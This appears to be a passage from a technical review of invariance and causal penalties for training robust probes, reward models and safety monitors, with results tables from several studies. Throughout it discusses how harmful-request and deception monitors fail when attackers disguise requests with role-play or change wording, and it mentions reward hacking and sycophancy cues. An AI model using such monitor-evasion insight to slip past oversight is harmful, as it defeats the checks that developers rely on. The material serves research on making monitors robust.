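The joint loss trains both directions to predict the label together. The second term requires each residual to predict the label by itself, which keeps the residual from becoming an arbitrary direction. The last term is optional and acts only on the shared score. Karlekar and colleagues offer three versions of $\Omega$: the squared IRM gradient averaged over environments, the variance of the risk across environments, and the gap between the highest risk and the average. With two environments, the variance is a quarter of the squared risk difference, so it is zero for any predictor with equal risk in both, even one that uses an unstable cue.

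Because the directions are orthogonal, each environment's vector splits uniquely into a shared part and an additional part. Orthogonality does not make the two scores independent, because activations are correlated across directions, and CARE has no equivalent of Jiang and Veitch's independence penalty. Both directions are scaled to length 1, so the residual gets the same weight as the shared direction in the combined score, even in an environment where the residual adds little.

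The shared score is the relevant one for most monitors, because attackers don't reveal which requests are disguised. The combined score would suit a developer who runs separate monitors for, say, coding agents and customer-service chats.

The paper proves that CARE can recover the true directions under two conditions. First, the difference between the classes in environment $e$ must have the form $v^* + \gamma v_e$, where $v^*$ is the shared direction, $v_e$ is a direction specific to that environment and orthogonal to $v^*$, both have length 1, and $\gamma$ is greater than 1. Second, some weighted sum of the specific directions, with weights that add up to 1, must equal zero. With two environments, this means that the specific directions are exact opposites. Because $\gamma$ exceeds 1, the class differences in the two environments are then more than 90° apart, and in the paper's model a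 probe that used one environment's direction would rank examples from the other backwards. This is an extreme case, and two of the paper's three tasks have only two environments. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so CARE may also work well when they don't hold, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The proof also treats everything that separates the classes as part of the concept. If all the lies in the training data were told on instruction, the trace of that instruction separates the classes in the same way in every environment, and the shared direction will include it.

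## Do the penalties work when a spurious cue reverses?

Penalties can work when a spurious cue reverses, and the clearest evidence is for IRM. In nine tests where a cue helped during training and then pointed to the wrong answer, IRM beat ordinary training every time. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers built training environments in which the cue's reliability varied. Invariance penalties achieved much less where the environments did not vary in this way.

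### Nine tests with a reversed cue

Grunenwald and colleagues trained a linear layer on the output of a frozen DistilBERT, once in the ordinary way and once with the IRM penalty, so the two classifiers differed only in their training objective. They used three tasks: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, sorting news articles into four topics, and distinguishing plot summaries of thrillers from those of romances. The first two are causal and the third is anti-causal.

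For each task, they created a cue in three ways, one for each origin of spurious cues:

- The label produces the cue. The researchers inserted a neutral word, such as "moon" for one class and "sun" for the other, before common words like "the" and "of". It matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the reversed test it never did.
- A confounder produces the cue. A hidden variable biased the recorded label and also determined the inserted word, which contradicted the variable 1% of the time in one environment and 10% in the other. In the reversed test it always did.
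- Selection produces the cue. Here the researchers inserted nothing and instead kept more of the examples that fitted a pattern, such as long romances and short thrillers. The pattern held for 70% of one environment, 90% of the other and none of the reversed test.

Accuracy, where guessing would give 0.25 on the news articles and 0.5 on the other two tasks:

| Origin of the cue | Task | No shift, ordinary | No shift, IRM | Reversed, ordinary | Reversed, IRM |
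|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Reviews | 0.814 | 0.758 | 0.117 | 0.672 |
| Label | News | 0.810 | 0.769 | 0.417 | 0.798 |
| Label | Plots | 0.812 | 0.790 | 0.147 | 0.728 |
| Confounder | Reviews | 0.869 | 0.833 | 0.501 | 0.638 |
| Confounder | News | 0.862 | 0.745 | 0.244 | 0.699 |
| Confounder | Plots | 0.740 | 0.718 | 0.622 | 0.691 |
| Selection | Reviews | 0.843 | 0.788 | 0.544 | 0.721 |
| Selection | News | 0.926 | 0.881 | 0.756 | 0.836 |
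| Selection | Plots | 0.794 | 0.716 | 0.209 | 0.701 |

IRM gained 6.9 to 58.1 points when the cue reversed (32.5 on average) and lost 2.2 to 11.7 points when nothing shifted (5.2 on average). The ordinary classifier's accuracy of 0.117 on a two-class task means that it followed the inserted word to the wrong answer about 88% of the time. IRM probably still relied on the cues to some extent too, since it was less accurate on reversed data than on unshifted data in eight of the nine tests.

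Wrong labels widened the gap between ordinary training and IRM. The researchers corrupted some training labels before inserting the words, so the words still matched the recorded labels as often as before, but the rest of the text became less informative. On the plot summaries, raising the share of wrong labels from 0% to 25% reduced ordinary training's accuracy with the cue reversed from 0.516 to 0.075, while IRM's rose from 0.685 to 0.738. This result is relevant to safety monitors because their labels are often doubtful.

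The confounding results are less secure than the rest. In a separate comparison of penalty strengths, averaged over several cue strengths, ordinary training beat IRM in every confounding test. On news with 20% wrong labels, for example, ordinary training scored 0.814 and IRM scored 0.770. But the paper's text says that IRM consistently came out ahead. The different cue strengths may explain part of the discrepancy with the table above, but the paper does not discuss that discrepancy.

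The confounding tests also kept the hidden variable's effect on the label constant. Grunenwald and colleagues note that IRM fails if this effect differs between environments, because there is then no stable relation to find.

### The gap between environments

IRM can only detect a cue whose reliability varies between environments, so the researchers also tested how much variation it needs. They kept the cue's average agreement with the label at 85% and changed how much that agreement differed between the two environments. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start removing the cue, and accuracy on reversed data tended to rise as the difference grew.

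This trend follows from the formula for IRMv1. If a classifier uses only the cue, with the weight $a$ that ordinary training would choose, and the agreement rates in the two environments differ by $\Delta$, the penalty is $\tfrac12\lambda a^2\Delta^2$. In the earlier example of an instruction to lie, rates of 80% and 90% give a penalty of 1.5 at $\lambda = 100$, which is larger than the classifier's total risk. Rates of 84% and 86% give only 0.06. A gap one fifth as wide needs a $\lambda$ 25 times as large to produce the same penalty.

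Detecting small gaps also requires a lot of data. The full training sets had about 35,000 to 50,000 examples per environment. With only 1,000 examples in each, two environments with the same true rate of 85% would typically differ by 1.6 points by chance, so a real gap of two points would be hard to recognise.

### Gender and profession

To test a more natural cue than an inserted "moon", Grunenwald and colleagues used biographies of people in different professions, in which names and pronouns reveal gender. Each classifier had to separate a mostly male profession from a mostly female one, such as physicians from nurses. In one training environment, 99% of people had the typical gender for their profession, and in the other, 80% did. In the reversed test nobody did, so all the nurses were men and all the physicians were women.

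Across ten pairs of professions, average accuracy was 43.35% with ordinary training and 78.78% with IRM. IRM helped more on the five pairs with the most similar biographies, where accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3%, than on the five least similar pairs, where it rose from 58.4% to 85.3%. This makes sense because gender is more useful to a classifier when little else separates the professions. The hardest pair was attorneys and paralegals, where IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, still slightly worse than guessing.

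The association between gender and profession occurs naturally in these data, but the researchers created the environments by resampling the biographies to get the two rates. They also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because the vocabulary of each profession was otherwise so informative that a classifier would hardly have relied on gender. The results are therefore better evidence of what IRM can do once a classifier relies on gender than of how often that happens.

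### How strong should the penalty be?

The nine tests used $\lambda = 100$. The researchers chose it from four values by accuracy on the reversed data, and it was best or nearly best in 31 of 48 comparisons. A developer cannot choose this way, because the reversed data are not available before the monitor is deployed. Accuracy usually varied little between values of $\lambda$, but when article length was the cue in the news task and 20% of the labels were wrong, it was 0.797 at $\lambda = 100$ and 0.612 at $\lambda = 125$.

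The difficulty is clearest in an experiment on film reviews, where the classifier had to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers replaced an actor's name in 5% of the training reviews. In one environment, the replacement was always Morgan Freeman in positive reviews and Adam Sandler in negative ones. In the other, this held 85% of the time. They then tested the classifier on three versions of each review: the original, one with the actor who matched its label, and one with the actor who contradicted it.

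To measure reliance on the names, they subtracted the accuracy on misleading versions from the accuracy on the originals. They did this separately for negative and positive reviews and then averaged the two drops:

| Penalty | Accuracy on all versions | Average drop | Drop on negative reviews | Drop on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.739 | 0.186 | 0.221 | 0.151 |
| $\lambda = 10$ | 0.745 | 0.146 | 0.179 | 0.114 |
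| $\lambda = 25$ | 0.740 | 0.120 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| $\lambda = 50$ | 0.732 | 0.082 | 0.134 | 0.031 |
| $\lambda = 75$ | 0.726 | 0.061 | 0.124 | −0.001 |
| $\lambda = 100$ | 0.704 | 0.049 | 0.148 | −0.051 |

Someone choosing $\lambda$ by accuracy would pick 10, but its advantage over ordinary training is within the variation between runs, and it leaves almost four fifths of the measured reliance in place. Accuracy across all versions is a poor guide because the cue helps on some versions and hurts on others, and these effects partly cancel out. The ordinary classifier scored 0.870 with the matching actor and 0.574 with the misleading one.

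The average drop overstates the improvement at $\lambda = 100$, because opposite errors partly cancel. Judged by that average, $\lambda = 100$ would be the best choice, since it seems to remove most of the reliance while lowering accuracy by 3.5 points. But putting Morgan Freeman into a negative review still lowers accuracy by 14.8 points, while putting Adam Sandler into a positive review raises it by 5.1 points. The classifier still responds to both names, and its response to Sandler has changed direction. Averaging the sizes of the two changes without their signs gives 0.063 at $\lambda = 75$ and 0.100 at $\lambda = 100$, so by this measure the stronger penalty left more reliance. A developer of a safety monitor would likewise need to check harmful and harmless examples separately.

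The best penalty strength $\lambda$ also depends on how common the cue is. Accuracy was highest at $\lambda = 10$ when the actors appeared in 10% of the training reviews, and at $\lambda = 25$ and $\lambda = 50$ when they appeared in 25%. For the biographies, the researchers used $\lambda = 1{,}000$. With only two training environments, holding one out to choose $\lambda$ would not work, because IRM would have just one left and nothing to compare it with.

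### Harmful requests and toxic statements

Karlekar and colleagues tested CARE on three concepts: harmful requests, toxic statements about social groups, and whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The first two are relevant to safety. They trained probes on the activations of GPT-2, Gemma 2B, Qwen2.5 7B and Ministral 3B. They compared CARE with an ordinary logistic probe, the difference between the class averages, single probes trained with IRM or similar methods, and a two-stage version of CARE that learns the shared direction first.

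For harmful requests, the environment was the style of the prompt. In the 500 training prompts, 95% of harmful requests used role-play or some other disguise and 95% of harmless ones were plain. The reversed test swapped these proportions. Accuracy in per cent:

| Model and layer | Test data | Ordinary probe | IRM | CARE, shared score | CARE, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, layer 10 | As in training | 94.5 | 94.3 | 91.0 | 96.7 |
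| Gemma 2B, layer 10 | Reversed | 46.5 | 47.5 | 81.5 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 10 | As in training | 94.6 | 94.4 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 10 | Reversed | 33.6 | 29.5 | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 15 | As in training | 94.1 | 93.6 | 93.6 | 94.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, layer 15 | Reversed | 37.2 | 30.7 | 51.5 | 47.3 |

CARE's shared score held up well on Gemma. On Qwen it beat the other methods but did no better than guessing, or worse.

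IRM did not help at all because each environment contained only one value of the cue, so a probe could rely on the cue completely without breaking any invariance condition. Suppose a probe reads only the style, giving every disguised prompt a 95% probability of harm and every plain prompt 5%. These probabilities match the actual rates of harm in both environments, so the IRM penalty is zero. The probe's risk is also the same in both, about 0.20, so a penalty on differences in risk would be zero as well. In the tests by Grunenwald and colleagues, each environment contained both values of the cue, and the cue's reliability differed between environments.

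CARE's success on Gemma is weak evidence for causal penalties, because the version that the researchers selected there, using validation data, has no invariance penalty. Averaged over ten combinations of task, model and layer, adding the IRM penalty to CARE lowered the shared score's accuracy from 84.5% to about 71%. Penalising the variance of the risk instead raised accuracy to about 88%, and penalising the gap between the worst environment and the average raised it to about 89%. These figures appear to come from validation data in which the training correlation still held, so they do not measure how the penalties affect accuracy after a reversal.

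In the grammar task, CARE's gain did not depend on correct environment labels. Karlekar and colleagues randomly flipped up to half of the labels, and at half, the labels carry no information about the environment. On Ministral, the shared score was 77.6% accurate on reversed data with correct labels and between 72.4% and 77.4% accurate with corrupted ones, compared with 7.2% for an ordinary probe.

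Most of this gain must come from something other than comparing environments. The second direction, which is orthogonal to the shared one, may capture the strongest signal in the training data, so that the shared direction fits a different signal. If so, adding the second direction back should restore the cue, and on Ministral this did reduce accuracy with the cue reversed from 79.4% to 6.1%.

The toxicity test changed the mix of social groups instead of reversing a cue. In training, 65% of the statements were about LGBTQ people, and in testing 65% were about another group. CARE had higher average accuracy than the best baseline on two layers of GPT-2 (64.5% versus 61.0%, and 68.5% versus 61.1%) and on Ministral (79.0% versus 75.6%). The shared score was also the most accurate method in 11 of 15 comparisons on groups that were absent from training.

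Karlekar and colleagues also applied the harmful-request probes to 400 prompts from WildGuard, a different dataset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts in each style. On Gemma, the shared score reached 79.7%, against 66.5% for the best baseline. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to using a monitor on new data, but it again used the version of CARE without a penalty.

### Penalties in reward models

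A developer who can name the spurious cue does not need environments that expose it. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty to reward models built on Llama 3 8B. For the length cue, they sorted responses into 10, 20 or 30 length ranges and penalised differences in score distribution between every pair of ranges. A marginal version compared all responses together, while a conditional version compared preferred and rejected responses separately.

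In their test of sycophancy, the sentence "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer with 80% probability and the rejected one with 20%. They then trained a language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, and sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 answers contained the sentence for 92.7% of prompts. The marginal penalty reduced this share to 62.6%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 19.8%. The conditional penalty suits these data because the researchers added the sentence according to the label, making the cue an effect of the label.

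However, the test has little to do with real sycophancy, because the user in the prompt template suggests the correct answer, so "Yes, you are right" is true. The experiment shows that the penalty can suppress a known phrase, but not that it makes a model contradict a user who is wrong.

In their length experiments, Wang and colleagues trained models with many combinations of settings. The causal penalties generally led to higher win rates against a common baseline than an ordinary reward model with an explicit length penalty. Reward models with stronger causal penalties also ranked shorter responses higher, which could reflect either a weaker preference for length or a new preference for brevity.

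The conditional penalty was sometimes harmful. In one experiment on film reviews, every positive review in the training data mentioned a particular concept, such as music or acting. The conditional penalty reduced the measured bias towards the concept, but average accuracy fell from about 74% to 59%. The marginal penalty raised average accuracy to 88%. When accuracy is close to chance, a low bias score is poor evidence that a penalty worked, because a classifier that guesses at random would also show no bias.

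Some methods try to remove cues that nobody has named. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, propose CausalRM, which maps a response's activation to a "causal" part $z_c$ of 128 numbers and a remainder $z_n$ of 512. The reward depends only on $z_c$. A second predictor tries to guess the preferred response from $z_n$, and the encoder learns to make it fail. The encoder's objective is

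$$\mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \lambda_1\,\mathrm{KL}_c + \lambda_2\,\mathcal L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3\,\mathrm{KL}_n - \lambda_4\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}} .$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss on preferences and $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss of the second predictor. The two KL terms limit how much information each part carries, and $\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}$ is the error in reconstructing the original activation from both parts together.

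Yang and colleagues also planted a phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", in 80% of preferred training answers and 20% of rejected ones. In the test data it appeared in 30% of both, so the cue became uninformative instead of reversing. They compared CausalRM with the MMD penalty, with ODIN, which separates quality from a named cue, and with InfoRM, which limits the information in the activation without splitting it. Accuracy at picking the preferred answer, in per cent:

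| Reward model | Needs the cue named | Same dataset | Four other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 59.2 | 53.9 |
| ODIN | Yes | 66.7 | 57.5 |
| MMD penalty | Yes | 67.1 | 57.9 |
| InfoRM | No | 66.8 | 57.3 |
| CausalRM | No | 70.6 | 61.2 |

Without the planted phrase, the ordinary reward model had scored 70.6% on the same dataset, so the MMD penalty recovered about two thirds of the loss. CausalRM was also the least sensitive to length. When the researchers grouped correct maths solutions by length, the standard deviation of the groups' average scores was 0.03 for CausalRM, 0.09 with the MMD penalty and 0.12 for ODIN. CausalRM still responded to errors. When the researchers changed only the final answer of a correct solution to a wrong one, CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary model.

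The results are more convincing than the causal explanation for them. Nothing in the objective distinguishes a planted phrase from real quality, since both predict the preferred answer in training. The preference loss therefore pushes the phrase into $z_c$, and the second predictor helps push it out of $z_n$, which is the opposite of what the method needs. Yang and colleagues prove that the causal part is identifiable if the data come from sufficiently varied environments and the learned part is independent of the environment, but their training procedure uses no environment labels. Limiting information with the two KL terms seems to matter most. Removing them reduced accuracy on the same dataset from 70.6% to 46.0%, whereas removing the second predictor reduced it only to 67.3%.

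When a cue is easy to edit, developers can change only that cue and compare the two versions directly. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and labelled whether the difference should affect the answer. Where it should not, they trained a language model to answer both prompts equally well, and reported smaller differences between groups with no loss of overall quality. Their method changes the language model's answers, but similar pairs could test whether a monitor's score depends on an irrelevant attribute.

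### Why natural benchmarks found no consistent gain

Earlier evaluations of IRM were much less favourable. As Grunenwald and colleagues recount, a large 2021 benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cast doubt on whether IRM improves on ordinary training. WILDS, another 2021 benchmark, covers naturally occurring shifts and includes text. It also found no consistent advantage for IRM.

The most important difference is probably where the environments come from. In a natural benchmark, they reflect how people happened to collect the data. IRM can therefore miss a spurious cue because it is equally reliable in all of them, or discourage the use of a useful feature because it varies between them. Dranker, He and Belinkov compared natural and constructed environments on one task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text. It did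 better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

A complete reversal is also the test most likely to favour a penalty. The accuracies in the nine tests imply that, if deployment mixed unshifted and reversed examples, IRM would have the higher overall accuracy once reversed examples made up 4% to 36% of the mixture, depending on the test. If a natural shift only weakens the cue, or affects few examples, IRM can lose more accuracy where the cue still holds than it gains elsewhere.

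None of these studies tests a causal penalty on a deployed safety monitor. Real conversations would probably resemble the natural benchmarks more than the ones with planted cues, unless the developer sorted them into environments that expose a particular cue. The developer would have to know the cue to do this, even though IRM's objective does not include it.

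## Do causal predictors hold up better under natural shifts?

On ordinary tabular data, predictors that use only causes of the target hold up no better under natural shifts than predictors that use every available input, and they often do worse. The best evidence is in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Unlike the experiments with reversed cues, this study used differences that already existed in the data, such as those between regions or patient groups.

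### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt collected 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained each predictor in one or more environments and tested it in a new one. To sort the inputs, they consulted published studies and a medical practitioner. They counted an input as causal only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. A wider "arguably causal" set added inputs whose influence on the target is plausible but uncertain, or may run in both directions.

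For diabetes, the causal inputs were sex, education, marital status and having smoked at least 100 cigarettes. Obesity was only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also make people gain weight. High blood pressure counted as an effect.

| Task | New environment | All inputs | Arguably causal | Causal | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income of at least $56,000 | New England | 23 | 15 | 4 | 60–80% |
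| Unemployment | People without a high school diploma | 26 | 21 | 11 | 95–96% |
| Diabetes | Different racial groups | 25 | 17 | 4 | 82.5–83.5% |
| Death in hospital | Medicare patients | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 | 87–89% |

The accuracies are approximate because Nastl and Hardt report them only in charts. Each range runs from the weakest predictor to the strongest, including one that always gives the most common answer. On diabetes, even the best predictor was only about a percentage point more accurate than that baseline, while on income the choice of inputs made a large difference to accuracy.

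The researchers tried about 42,000 models in total, using 12 to 23 learning methods with 50 settings each for every set of inputs. Using all inputs gave the highest accuracy, within the margin of error, in all 16 tasks, both in the training environments and in the new one. The arguably causal inputs came second and the causal ones last.

In seven tasks, predictors using all inputs lost significantly less accuracy than causal predictors when moved to a new environment. Causal predictors lost less only when predicting deaths in hospital. There, the causal predictor gave nearly everyone the most common answer, and a predictor can look very stable when it ignores its inputs.

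Adding effects of the target to the causal inputs also improved accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks that included such effects. For example, the number of weeks worked is an effect of the target when predicting unemployment. Used alone, these effects predicted no better than always giving the same answer in the training environments, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new environment.

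Eight tasks had enough training environments to test penalties, including IRM and a penalty on the variance of the risk. None of the causal methods beat ordinary training on the arguably causal inputs. In three of the tasks, IRM's accuracy was indistinguishable from that of one of the hand-picked causal sets. Nastl and Hardt suggest that the models trained with penalties may have learned similar causal features, or may have learned little.

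The study's weak point is its short lists of causal inputs. For income, the list was age, sex, race and place of birth. It left out education, occupation and working hours because income can affect all of them. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal predictors did little more than give the most common answer. In theory, a predictor that uses all the direct causes will be stable, but these predictors plainly lacked some of those causes.

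The arguably causal sets are a fairer test. Using them did less harm, but they still did not beat the full set. In 15 of 16 tasks, the arguably causal and full sets lost about the same amount of accuracy in the new environment.

Nastl and Hardt trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check whether mistakes in how they sorted the inputs explained the result. Removing any one causal input did not help, except in a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly. They also tried 500 random subsets of the inputs in each of 14 tasks, and only that task had subsets that beat the full set. All of those subsets lacked the same input, the skill that the question tests. This fits poorly with the causal view, because the skill is one of the most obvious causes in the study. The results also held for balanced accuracy, so rare outcomes such as diabetes do not explain them.

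These checks cannot rule out a better selection of inputs. The income task alone has about eight million possible subsets, and removing one input at a time does not test for several mistakes at once. But a developer who picks inputs by expert judgement would face the same uncertainty.

### Did the study test causal prediction?

The main objection to Nastl and Hardt's study is that the chosen inputs lacked the stability that causal theory assumes. *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (Machlanski, Riley and colleagues, 2025) supports this objection with Nastl and Hardt's own measurements of concept shift, a change in how an input relates to the target. It examines three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full predictors: income, voting and public health insurance.

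Many of the inputs with the largest concept shifts were ones Nastl and Hardt had labelled causal or arguably causal. These included place of birth and race for income, and age and difficulties with vision or thinking for public health insurance. Many non-causal inputs hardly shifted, so a predictor with access to them would do better. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt's study tests whether the assumptions of causal prediction hold, not whether causal predictors generalise better when those assumptions hold.

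They infer that the unstable inputs were either mislabelled or confounded by something unmeasured. A third possibility is that other causes became more or less common, as with the incentive to lie. For example, place of birth may well influence income but still predict it differently in New England.

The reply also includes a simulation in which causal inputs do win:

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf b^\top \mathbf r + \text{noise}.$$

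Here $x$ is the causal input, $\mathbf r$ contains the other inputs, and $s$ is 1 in training. The predictor that uses all inputs does better if $s$ stays at 1, but the one that uses only $x$ does better if $s$ becomes −1.

A simple case shows how large the change must be. Suppose all inputs are independent with mean zero and variance 1, $\mathbf b$ has length 1, and the noise has variance 1. The full predictor then has a risk of $1+(1-s)^2$ and the causal one a risk of $1+s^2$. With $s=1$ the risks are 1 and 2, and with $s=-1$ they are 5 and 2. They are equal at $s=\tfrac12$, so the other inputs must lose more than half of their effect before dropping them lowers the risk.

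The simulation is a weaker argument about causality than it looks, because its "non-causal" inputs appear in the equation that generates $y$. On the usual reading, they are causes whose effect changes. The simulation shows that an input with a reversed effect does harm, which neither side disputes.

Nastl and Hardt also ran simulations, shifting one kind of variable at a time. Causal inputs performed better only when a strong shift changed nothing but the target's effects. Machlanski and colleagues likewise accept that a small shift may not cancel the advantage of a spurious input.

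The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt write that "our findings don't contradict the theory" and that its assumptions are unlikely to hold in such data. The reply is right that the study cannot be evidence against a predictor that has all the causes and a stable mechanism. But the finding still holds in practice, because developers rarely have either. Checking each input for stability first, as the reply suggests, would help only if inputs that were stable across the training environments stayed stable in the next one. The reply points to shifts between training and test environments, which a developer cannot measure in advance.

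### Why non-causal inputs can help

Hidden common causes may explain much of the pattern. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) consider an unrecorded confounder $U$. If $U$ becomes more common, an input that carries information about it can improve predictions, even if that input influences nothing.

Suppose again that a model lies in 20% of uninstructed cases when it has an incentive and in 2% when it has none, and that none of the deception monitor's inputs record the incentive. Suppose also that 90% of conversations with an incentive are about sales, compared with 10% of the others, but that the topic itself does not make the model lie.

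| Share of conversations with an incentive | Lies in sales conversations | Lies in other conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (training) | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| 50% (deployment) | 18.2% | 3.8% |

The relation between topic and lying is unstable, so an invariance penalty could discourage the monitor from using the topic. But in both environments, sales conversations contain about five times as many lies as other conversations, and a monitor that ignored the topic would give both kinds the same score.

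Some of the non-causal inputs in the 16 tasks look like proxies of this kind. Removing the hospital from the sepsis data or the state from the hypertension data significantly lowered accuracy in the new environment. Nastl and Hardt suggest that different hospitals treat patients with different risks, and that the state reflects social and economic conditions.

Reddy and colleagues simulated environments that differed in the average of a hidden variable. The target rose with the observed input inside every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope. IRM and a penalty on the variance of the risk gave similar results. Adding summary statistics for each environment, such as the average of the input, corrected the sign of the slope, and a proxy for the hidden variable improved predictions further. An invariance penalty could not have solved this problem because the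 stable relation involves a variable missing from the data.

Nastl and Hardt offer a simpler explanation. If a new environment contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, the best predictor from the old environment is still the best one, provided the change in proportions depends only on the inputs. If the change also depends on the label, as when harmful requests become rarer among disguised prompts, the best prediction changes too, and a cue that used to indicate harm can come to indicate a harmless request.

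### The penalty on altered cells

Berarducci and colleagues tested causal regularisation itself under many real changes. They used measurements of gene activity in single human cells, taken after researchers had interfered with particular genes. The task was to predict one gene's activity from that of nine others.

The first training environment contained 11,485 cells in which no gene had been targeted. The second contained 1,120 cells, each with an intervention on one of four input genes. The researchers fitted ordinary least squares and causal regularisation once each, then compared their squared errors in 417 environments with interventions absent from the training data.

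| Training cells per environment | Penalty $\lambda$ chosen by cross-validation | Least squares had lower error | Causal regularisation had lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11,485 and 1,120 | 1.93 | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.28 | 22.8% | 77.2% |

Most differences were small in both comparisons. With the full sample, least squares won more often but narrowly, and causal regularisation sometimes won by more, so the 75% figure does not show which method had the lower average error. With 100 cells per environment, causal regularisation helped most where least squares made its largest errors.

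Berarducci and colleagues explain the first result by noting that many of the changes were mild. By an approximate classification, 121 of the 417 environments were close enough to the pooled training data for the guarantee to cover them without any penalty. The chosen penalty extended the guarantee to another 77, leaving 219, more than half, outside it. Some of the penalty's largest gains in the small-sample test came in these 219 environments, but the theorem did not guarantee them.

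The reversal with fewer cells is harder to attribute to causality. Least squares is noisy in small samples, and many penalties reduce that noise. The experiment did not include ridge regression, which would have shown whether comparing environments helped beyond reducing noise. It also tested the same pair of fitted predictors in all 417 environments, so another draw of 100 cells might have given a different percentage.

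### When the most stable weights are not causal

A penalty can also succeed at making a predictor robust while moving it away from the causal weights. Berarducci and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulation in which an input $X_1$ causes the target, the target causes $X_2$, and a hidden variable $H$ influences both $X_1$ and the target:

$$X_1 = H + \varepsilon_1 + A_1,\qquad Y = X_1 + H + \varepsilon_Y + A_Y,\qquad X_2 = -Y + \varepsilon_2 + A_2 .$$

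The hidden variable and the noise terms each have variance 1. The shifts $A_1$, $A_Y$ and $A_2$ are zero in the first environment. In the second, they have means of 2, 3 and 1 and variances of 1, 4 and 1. The causal weights are 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, but as the penalty grows, the estimated weights approach 0.44 and −0.92.

The reason is the shift $A_Y$, which changes the target directly. A predictor with the causal weights cannot account for this change, so its error includes the whole shift. But $X_2$ is an effect of the target and changes with it, so a large negative weight on $X_2$ recovers most of the shift.

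The equations give the size of the benefit:

| Weights on $X_1$ and $X_2$ | Risk in the first environment | Risk in the second environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 (causal) | 2.0 | 15.0 |
| 0.44 and −0.92 (limit of the penalty) | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The non-causal weights perform better in both environments and are much more stable. For a deception monitor, $A_Y$ could be a new version of the model that lies more often for reasons not captured by any input. The answer to "Did you lie?" might still reveal the increase, while a monitor that used only known causes would miss it.

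The benefit depends on $X_2$ continuing to measure the target in the same way. If something changed $X_2$ alone, the non-causal predictor's error would rise by about 85% of the squared shift, while the causal predictor's error would not change. A developer cannot tell from the two training environments which kind of change will come next.

Even when the target's mechanism is stable, the penalty may not change much. Berarducci and colleagues also applied it to a physical device with lights and sensors whose causal graph is known. In 521 of 1,378 pairs of environments, cross-validation set the penalty to zero. In the other 857, the share of non-causes that a significance test wrongly identified as causes fell from 35.9% to 31.9%, while the number of true causes found stayed at about 3.2 out of five.

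### A useful feature that invariance rules out

Veitch and colleagues prove that the best counterfactually invariant predictor does not always have the lowest worst-case risk, even if every mechanism stays the same. It must ignore any feature that the irrelevant attribute influences, even one that is useful in every environment.

Their counterexample needs only three variables that are each 0 or 1. The target $Y$ and the attribute $Z$ together determine the input, which is 1 only if both are 1:

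$$X = Y \wedge Z.$$

Suppose $Y$ marks a deceptive answer, $Z$ marks a financial topic, and $X$ is a phrase the model uses only when it lies about finance. Whenever the phrase appears, the answer is deceptive, no matter how strongly lying and finance are correlated.

An invariant monitor cannot use the phrase, because changing the topic of a deceptive answer would remove the phrase and the score must stay the same. With no other input, the monitor gives every answer the same score. If half the answers are deceptive and half are about finance, independently of each other, this monitor is right 50% of the time, while flagging the phrase would be right 75% of the time. If the correlation changed so that only one in ten deceptive answers concerned finance, flagging the phrase would still be right 55% of the time.

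Veitch and colleagues prove that the best invariant predictor does have the lowest worst-case risk under certain conditions. The main condition is that no part of the text depends on both the target and the attribute in this way. The data must also contain more than one label for each value of the attribute. Under these conditions, any predictor that benefits from the correlation between target and attribute does worse when that correlation reverses. A developer would find the main condition hard to verify in real text, where topic and intent jointly shape most sentences.

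### Average accuracy or the worst case?

A developer must choose between making a monitor as accurate as possible on average and protecting against the worst case. Results on the 16 tasks favour using every input when the goal is average accuracy under ordinary shifts. The tasks show few signs of the sharp reversals that would justify leaving out useful inputs.

Reversals do happen outside experiments, though, and Nastl and Hardt describe one. Researchers built a model to find pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, so that doctors could treat them at home. In the hospital data, patients with asthma died less often than others because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model's predictions to send them home would have caused the shift, by removing the treatment that kept them alive.

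Monitors for harmful requests face a similar problem, since attackers adapt to them. If a monitor relies on the usual wording of an attack, people who want to get past it will look for other wordings. The cases it fails on then become more common, so its average accuracy on past traffic is a poor guide to its future accuracy. This argument is weaker for a monitor that checks a company's own agents for ordinary mistakes, because nobody is looking for cases it misses.

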